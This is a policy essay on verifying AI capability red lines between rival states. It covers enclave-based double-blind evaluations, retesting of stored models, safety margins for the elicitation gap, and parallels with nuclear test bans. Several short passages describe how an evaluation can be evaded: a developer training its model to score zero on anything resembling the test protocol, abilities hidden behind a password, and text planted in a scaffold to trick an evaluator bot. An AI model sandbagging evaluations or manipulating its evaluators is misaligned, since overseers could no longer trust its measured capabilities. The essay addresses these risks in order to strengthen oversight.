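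The definition counts assurances as information, which suggests a partial solution. B wants to read A's prompts partly to make sure that A isn't copying the weights. If hardware can assure B of this instead, B no longer needs the prompts for that purpose, and $R_B$ gets smaller. But B can't judge whether the scaffold was fair just from knowing that nothing left the machine, so part of the overlap remains.

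### The double-blind pilot of 2026

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2024 trial in which the British institute tested a model supplied by Anthropic inside a secure enclave. The trial put no secrets at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the biology questions were also public. Anthropic could read the institute's testing code but not its questions, and each side could refuse any computation. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours.

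In August 2026 Google announced a trial with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either testers had to show the developer their prompts or the developer had to hand over its weights. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft.

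The trial ran in Google's cloud on one NVIDIA H100 chip and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who don't trust each other can use such a machine. The processor contains a secret key from the factory. It computes a code from all the software on the machine and signs the code with a key derived from that secret. Each party checks the signature and compares the code with the one for the software it agreed to. If the codes match, the party sends its files in encrypted form. The program runs only after both parties approve it, and the machine shuts down after delivering the result. Whoever started the machine can turn it off but has no other special power over it.

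AVERI and the Singapore institute couldn't see Gemini's weights, and Google could see neither their prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A diagram in the technical report shows only overall scores leaving the enclave. But the text describes AVERI's staff decrypting and judging the outputs, so the tester evidently saw individual answers. Google could accept that for a model it sells to the public, but B might not, because it fears distillation.

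Trask and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. Google's code for running Gemini uses private components that the team couldn't replace in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders also can't rebuild the exact operating system to check that it matches the published source. And Google's own service signed and verified the certificate meant to reassure outsiders.

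Speed was not a serious problem for Trask and colleagues, who put the extra computing in their set-up at less than 5 per cent and say that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort. A year earlier, the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which ran in an enclave on ordinary processors, had produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave.

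Like the older prototype, A and B should tie the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions to a single score and publish them together. If the two sides later argue about which model A tested, or with which file, they can settle it from the public record without opening anything.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agreed in March 2026 to do research with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, the model or the test has to stay confidential, for reasons that may include national security (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026)).

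### The same machine between rival states

Trask and colleagues say that defeating the enclave would take help from both the chip maker and the cloud provider. Companies may find it reasonable to assume that the two won't collude. But Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American, and a Chinese delegation would have to assume that Washington could pressure all three. In the pilot, Google also owned the model. An American delegation would have the same objection to a Chinese chip in a Chinese cloud.

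A and B could each supply a machine and run the test on both. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several kinds of enclave makes the result more trustworthy, because each party can rely on the one it trusts, but also makes leaks more likely, because a single broken enclave exposes everything. If an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking each machine, the chance that both report a false score is 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one leaks A's methods or B's weights is 19 per cent. Two hash functions can be combined so that only one needs to be secure, but keeping the methods and weights secret requires both machines to be secure.

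Even a single machine might not be secure against a state. B would have the machine in its own building, with a national laboratory nearby. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that NVIDIA hadn't designed its version of the hardware to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips hadn't been tested enough in the real world for anyone to be confident in them. They think secure testing between states could be several years away if the chips have flaws that nobody can repair. Researchers have since kept finding new attacks on this kind of hardware.

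The machine could stand in a data centre that both sides trust, perhaps in a third country. As a technical alternative, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that checks what the chip does. Tampering with the case would erase the secret keys. The design would be public, so both sides could inspect it. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to need occasional physical inspections, and nobody has yet built one ready for use.

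Model size is a more ordinary obstacle. Flash Lite ran on one chip, whereas the most advanced models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues name support for such models as their next step. Until somebody achieves that, A and B could run a sealed test only on small models, which are the least likely to be over the red line.

They would also have to agree on the code. Both parties in the pilot had to approve what ran, although each wanted to hide some of its own code. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out sensitive parts, while the software guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This suits a list of questions, but A's scaffold does little except send commands over a network. For a hacking test, the two sides would have to put all ten practice networks inside the protected machines and prove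 that no route led out, which would leave them with several hundred times more software to agree on.

If only the score leaves the enclave, B's weights are fairly safe. A score from 0 to 10 carries less than 3.5 bits of information, so hidden code couldn't smuggle out much of the model. But A's experts can't read the record of what the model did, which adaptive red-teaming depends on. They could seal a new batch of methods each night based on that day's score, but the score is a very poor guide to what went wrong. Or they could seal a program that reads the record inside the enclave and chooses the next step itself. Such a program can search through variations, but A would no longer have an expert reading the log and noticing anything odd.

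A gains the use of its best material. In an enclave, A could fine-tune a copy of B's model on the break-in records it left out of the frozen protocol, without showing them to B, and the machine could delete the copy afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues say their design could accommodate fine-tuning.

Sealing also changes when A should use its secret software flaw. In the earlier example, with possible stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, A used the flaw only at 32, because one use would destroy its value. Suppose instead that A has to reveal the flaw only after a failed test, which happens one time in ten. By the same formula, A should then use it at stakes of 8 or more. If the enclave also has a one-in-five chance of leaking each time, the threshold rises to 16. So A would use better methods in even a leaky enclave than on B's own computers, though probably not its very best ones in a routine test.

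### Keeping the sample

Sport has already dealt with people who prepare for a known test. The International Olympic Committee has stored athletes' samples since the 2004 Athens Games so that laboratories can retest them when better methods appear, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. After the 2016 Rio Games, it extended the storage period from eight years to ten. The World Anti-Doping Agency confirms that a sample that fails years later has the same legal effect as one that fails at once.

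The retests found far more than the original tests. The figures come from *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee’s anti-doping policies*:

| Games | Samples at the time | Positive at the time | Samples tested again | Positive on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 54 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |

These figures show how much the first tests missed, but not how common doping was, because at least some of the retests were aimed at likely offenders. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* cites a study of the 134 doping violations that changed medal results at the Summer Games between 1968 and 2012. Retests of stored samples uncovered 57 per cent of them.

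Weightlifters are the clearest case. Many passed the original tests because they had stopped taking steroids early enough for the traces that laboratories could then detect to leave their bodies. Scientists later discovered longer-lasting traces, which doubled the period in which some steroids were detectable. The lifters couldn't have prepared for a test that hadn't been invented yet. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* reports that retesting caught 61 lifters from the two Games, including 34 medallists.

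A and B could store models in the same way, with B keeping the tested version for ten years so that A could test it again with new methods. This would be easier than storing urine, because B can keep the file itself. B can't alter the file without changing the fingerprint, so it could only claim to have lost it. The agreement can treat a lost file as a failed test. Repeated testing also doesn't use up the file.

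Stored models would also make disclosure less damaging to A. After A reveals a method, B can train its next model to resist it, but A can still use the method on the models already in storage because they don't change.

The comparison with sport has limits. An athlete who took steroids in 2008 was already breaking the rules, but B may have submitted in good faith a model that crosses the red line only with the methods of 2028. It would be fair to make B withdraw the model but not to accuse it of cheating. Late detection also does less good than in sport, where officials can reassign a medal, because no one can undo two years of cyberattacks.

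Retests may not deter much, either. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* cites research in which athletes rated retests half as strong a deterrent as the risk of getting caught soon after giving the sample. Similarly, a test in 2036 might not do much to deter a government that expects to be out of office by 2030.

### Spent methods and weak ones

One objection to disclosing methods after use is that it only postpones their loss. If A discloses everything after each test, B learns every method A has used. A benefits from running a test that B couldn't prepare for, but it would give up a lot in return. With four tests a year and three new methods in each, A would give away twelve methods a year.

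A gives away far less if it discloses only what a dispute requires. If one test in ten fails and A then discloses only the recipe that reached the trigger, it gives away one recipe every two and a half years. The complaint therefore applies mainly to full disclosure, although B would still learn something from the score alone under selective disclosure.

A similar calculation addresses the worry that each method can be used only once. Under full disclosure, A would need twelve good new methods a year, and its team would soon start holding back the best ones. Under selective disclosure, A can keep using a method until it succeeds, provided the enclave doesn't leak. A method that keeps failing isn't worth much, but A can run it again on each new model at almost no cost.

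It is harder to stop A from sealing weak methods. A knows how hard it tried, but its ministers and other governments that rely on the test may see only the score. A also has a motive to hold back its strong methods, as it did when negotiating the frozen protocol, because once A reveals a method, B can use it on A's own model.

The two sides could set a minimum for the testing by requiring A to run the frozen protocol along with its sealed methods. They could also have a third party check A's sealed program by running it on ten models with planted abilities. If the program finds the planted abilities in only four, everyone can see that a pass means little, without anyone having to read A's methods.

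### A panel that sees the methods

When B disputes a result, someone still has to read A's scaffold, but that could be a neutral panel rather than B. The panel could also watch a repeat of the run, then tell B only whether the score was genuine and whether the model had outside help. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne consider an intermediary of this kind and note that it needs no new technology, but they think it would be politically difficult because a model's owner would have to give up some control over the test.

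In sport, the IOC gave this sort of job, including choosing which samples to retest, to the International Testing Agency in 2019. But athletes have to accept the agency if they want to compete, while a powerful state can refuse. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust, and they propose their tamper-proof chips as a substitute. *Smart treaties* (2025), by contrast, concludes that it is hardly possible for software to enforce treaties automatically and that a trusted third party would have to arbitrate. Both arguments are persuasive, and for A and B they probably mean that chips can protect the secrets but people have to judge whether a scaffold was fair.

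The panel would be a security risk. If each of five members has a 5 per cent chance of leaking in any year, the chance of at least one leak is 23 per cent in the first year and 72 per cent over five years. Petrie and colleagues suggest a closed room from which readers can take away only what they remember. That would protect a long file of break-in records quite well, but not a software flaw that an expert can describe in one sentence. Most experts who can judge such a flaw learned their trade in some country's intelligence service.

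An AI system might do the reading instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals could jointly build an "evaluations bot" for tests that need deep access to a model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using trusted models as go-betweens for private tasks that cryptography can't yet handle. Inside the enclave, a bot could search A's scaffold for hidden passwords, answer yes or no, and then be deleted. It could also read the model's record and choose the next method, which would restore some of the adaptive testing that an enclave rules out.

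Both sides would have to trust the bot, but each would have a reason to attack it. A could plant text in its scaffold that tricks the bot into approving the scaffold, and B could train its model to give answers that trick the bot. Scher and Thiergart say such systems may need to resist jailbreaks better before anyone can rely on them.

For now, a small human panel seems more realistic, and A and B can limit the damage a leak could do. If the panel's members read a recipe only when B disputes a failed test, they will see at most about one every two and a half years, so a member who leaks will have little to pass on.

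## Allowing for the gap with margins and scheduled revisions

Sealed tests depend on hardware and panels that rivals may not trust for years. Until then, A and B could keep the frozen protocol, lower the trigger to allow for the elicitation gap, and revise the list of methods on fixed dates so that the gap stops growing.

### A trigger below the red line

A *safety margin* is the distance between the red line and the trigger. A and B already have a trigger of three networks, but they haven't said how many networks the red line stands for. Suppose they settle on five, so that a model is over the line if a determined adversary could use it to take over five of the ten. If they expect the protocol to miss two, they set the trigger at three. With $R$ for the red line and $\bar G$ for the average gap, the trigger is

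$$T=R-\bar G.$$

If the gap were always exactly two, this rule would never make a mistake. The mistakes come from not knowing the gap for a particular model. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from zero to four networks, and that A and B test 100 models. An adversary could use 20 of the models to take over one network and another 20 to take over two. For three and four networks there are 15 models each, for five and six there are 10 each, and for seven and eight there are 5 each. So 30 models are really over the line and 70 are under it. On average, the test makes these mistakes:

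| Trigger | Margin | Models over the line that pass | Models under the line that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 33 |

With no margin, the test misses more than half of the dangerous models. Each network added to the margin catches fewer additional dangerous models than the one before, and usually stops more harmless ones. The final addition catches two more dangerous models and stops 14 more harmless ones.

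When A tests B's model, a missed breach mostly hurts A, which may face the attack, while a false alarm hurts B, which loses a model it was entitled to use. If A and B consider a missed breach $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, a trigger of three is best only when $c$ is between 1.2 and 2.5. A trigger of two is best between 2.5 and 7, and a trigger of one is best above 7. Most defence ministries would probably put $c$ well above 7, and most technology companies well below it.

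Swapping roles makes each state face both problems, but not equally. If A leads in AI, it will have more models close to the line and so more false alarms. B might then support a wide margin simply because it slows A down.

Better knowledge of the gap helps both sides. If they could narrow the estimated range to between one and three networks, a trigger of three would produce about 8 mistakes instead of 15. They could also make false alarms less harmful by responding to a failed test with more thorough tests, and imposing a ban only if those confirm the result. But A would then have to decide again which methods to show.

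A margin can't protect against cheating. If B has trained its model to score zero on anything that resembles the protocol, the model passes at every trigger in the table.

### Where the number could come from

AI developers already use margins. In the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company even gave figures. It planned early-warning tests that a model would set off before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. (*Effective compute* combines a model's size, its training data and improvements in training methods.)

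That sixfold margin was meant to cover progress between rounds of tests, so A and B can't simply use it for the elicitation gap too. The AI Security Institute put the gain from elicitation alone at the equivalent of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which could use up most or all of the margin. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than the company's own assessors do, and concludes that its tests have to be conservative.

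The company's margin has also produced a false alarm. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, set off the alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At first the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level, but it concluded after further analysis that the model hadn't. The company then revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro doesn't set off the revised alert.

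Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro have each triggered Google's alert for cyberattacks, though Google judged each time that the model was below the dangerous level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google responded to these alerts by keeping safeguards in place, a much smaller step than withdrawing a model. It could also change its thresholds itself. But if B proposed a new threshold just after failing a test, A would assume B was acting in bad faith, even if B's reasons were good.

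Other companies' margins are vaguer. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores involve some judgement and cover only the companies' written policies, but a treaty margin copied from those policies would be a poor one.

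A and B could get better figures by measuring gaps on open models, which both can download. They could run the frozen protocol on twenty open models today, then have new teams attack the same models every year with the latest public methods. METR suggests a way to check a margin afterwards. The testers declare their margin large enough, a second team tries to improve on their results, and the testers later compare their forecast with what the model turned out to do.

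If the largest gap among the twenty was four networks, the next model has about a 1 in 21 chance of having a larger one, provided it resembles the others. It may not, because newer models tend to gain more from large budgets. The record would therefore be less useful for the models that worry A and B most than for ordinary ones.

### Reporting the gap and nothing else

A could also use its secret methods on downloaded models, since B wouldn't be watching. This suggests a bolder design, though it is an inference and not an established practice. Each state would test its own models at home, once with the frozen protocol and once with its best methods. It would tell the other side only the difference between the two scores, and the two states would set the margin accordingly.

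Neither state would share its methods, and each would use its best material on the models it knows best. But the other side can't check the reported gap without seeing the methods. Suppose B's model takes over two networks with the protocol and six with B's own methods. If B honestly reports a gap of four, the trigger falls to one and the model fails. If B falsely reports a gap of one, the trigger is four and the model passes. The further B's model exceeds the limit, the more B gains by underreporting the gap.

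A secure enclave wouldn't solve this, because B could seal a weak program. And if B's testers are worse than A's, even an honest report will be too low.

A large reported gap is easier to believe, because it counts against the state that reports it. A and B could also report gaps only for the twenty open models and use the larger of the two figures, so that neither would be deciding the outcome for a particular model. The state with the larger gap could still understate that gap to shrink the margin, but only down to the other state's figure. Either state could also exaggerate its gap to hold back a rival with more to lose. If B reports a gap of four, A also learns that B has methods worth stealing.

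### Adding methods on a schedule

A margin chosen in 2026 will be too small by 2028 if methods improve but the protocol does not change. Under *scheduled revision*, the two sides meet on fixed dates and add to the protocol the methods that both have learned since the last meeting. Adding these methods transfers little know-how because B already knows them.

The revision dates need to be close together. If better methods double the model's chance per attempt every year, as in the earlier example, a two-year-old protocol understates the average score by about four networks, and a six-month-old one by less than one. With frequent revisions, most of the margin could allow for methods that one side is keeping secret, which won't enter the protocol until both sides know them.

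AI developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with European law. The code already requires signatories to review their safety policies at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a policy is no longer adequate, and to log every change. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has the company reassess its most capable models every six months unless nothing relevant has changed.

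A company can revise its policy by itself, but A and B must both consent to any revision of their agreement. If B has a model that would fail with a new scaffold, B can keep the scaffold out by refusing to sign the revision. Instead of admitting why, it can say that the scaffold is unreliable or that its experts need another year to study it.

Two changes to the default would weaken this veto. A method could enter automatically six months after publication unless both sides object. Alternatively, the trigger could fall by one network whenever a revision date passes without agreement. Then, if B blocks the scaffold to protect a model that scores two, the trigger drops from three networks to two and the model fails anyway.

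A state could abuse the second rule by refusing every revision and letting the trigger fall until the other side had no usable models. Its own models would face the same trigger, so this would mainly appeal to a state that was far behind. A sensible agreement would let the trigger fall only once or twice before the dispute goes to a panel.

### A duty to try hard enough

The agreement could fix the standard of effort and leave the methods open, so that A and B would have no list to revise. The EU code, the best-developed rule of this kind, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception by the model. Its examples include changing the computing budget, the scaffold and the tools, and fine-tuning the model.

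The code also says a developer must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". This standard is close to the determined adversary in A and B's agreement, and it rises as attackers improve, so it doesn't go out of date. The code separately requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

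Some of this would be easy to check. Under the code, 20 business days is a suitable testing period for most serious risks, twice what A's visitors get. The code also lists qualifications for the testers, such as a doctorate or three years' relevant work. Its rules on protecting model weights describe one type of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to 1 million euros. A and B could also describe their adversary by staff, time and budget, though a national cyber command would have far more of all three.

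"State of the art" is much harder. Samwald and colleagues define it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", where best practice is what developers accept as the best way of assessing and reducing risks at a given time. Requiring more than developers generally accept is sensible if a regulator wants companies to keep improving, but two rivals would be signing up to a standard that by definition they haven't agreed on.

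European companies and their regulator can tolerate the vagueness because the regulator makes the final decision. The developers test their own models and report to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more samples of a model's answers. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

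A and B have no such office. If B tests its own model and reports two networks, A can object that B's scaffold was a year out of date, and B can reply that newer scaffolds are no better for this model. To win the argument, A would have to show what a better scaffold can do, which means revealing the scaffold. If A does the testing instead, B has the same trouble judging A's effort.

An outside judge could at least compare what each side says it did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation methods reported by eight American and Chinese developers with the code's rule. This works for published methods, but it relies on the developers having reported them accurately.

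The two sides would do better to judge a testing team's effort by its results. METR recommends that testers try their whole procedure on a familiar model, and perhaps on one with a password-locked ability. A and B could require a team to recover eight of ten planted abilities before its test counts. They could raise the difficulty every year without naming a method or deciding what the state of the art is. A team that passes might still miss an ability that nobody planted and that is harder to find, so A and B would still need a margin.

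### Three inspections or seven

Even with perfect statistics on the gap, the two governments would have to decide how many missed breaches they could accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need some on-site inspections. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven.

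No technical expert had calculated either number. Suppose the sensors left 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of them a bomb, and the inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding the bomb, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. Nobody can work out from physics which chance is enough. More inspections would also have given the inspectors more chances to spy. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, among other things, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

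According to Daley's summary of political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of getting caught. Neither side's standard for acceptable risk followed from the science alone.

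Opponents of an AI agreement could use the elicitation gap just as easily. They could cite the maths tests on which two methods together had the same effect as a 2,000-fold increase in training compute, and demand a margin so wide that every model fails. Supporters could cite equally real research, METR's experiment, in which outsiders added little to what the developer had done. The choice between a trigger of three and a trigger of two depends on $c$, how bad a missed breach is relative to a false alarm, which no experiment can measure.

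The measurements are still useful despite Gallagher's point, because good data can rule out triggers that hardly anyone would call adequate. In the earlier example, a trigger of five misses 17 of the 30 dangerous models. Ruling out triggers like that leaves politicians fewer to argue over. Daley suggests agreeing on the threats before the tests begin, disclosing who pays for the research and having independent teams repeat it. A panel with security clearance could handle the most sensitive work and publish only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

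### Starting the technical work before the treaty

Rivals can begin collecting such data before they agree on anything else. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later built its ideas into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, though he notes that the group worked within an established arms control system.

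A similar group for AI could start with the twenty open models. Its members would run the protocol, add public methods one at a time and record how much each one raises the score. They wouldn't need access to anyone's unreleased model or secret methods. Both delegations would then have the same table of gaps when they negotiated a margin, and neither could dismiss it as the other side's propaganda.

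Some of the methods the group measured would be out of date within two years, so it couldn't take two decades. Daley recommends short cycles that the participants can revise, perhaps beginning with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. A first round on open models might take a few months. The group would then have to keep running new rounds for as long as the agreement lasted, since every new generation of models could have a different gap.
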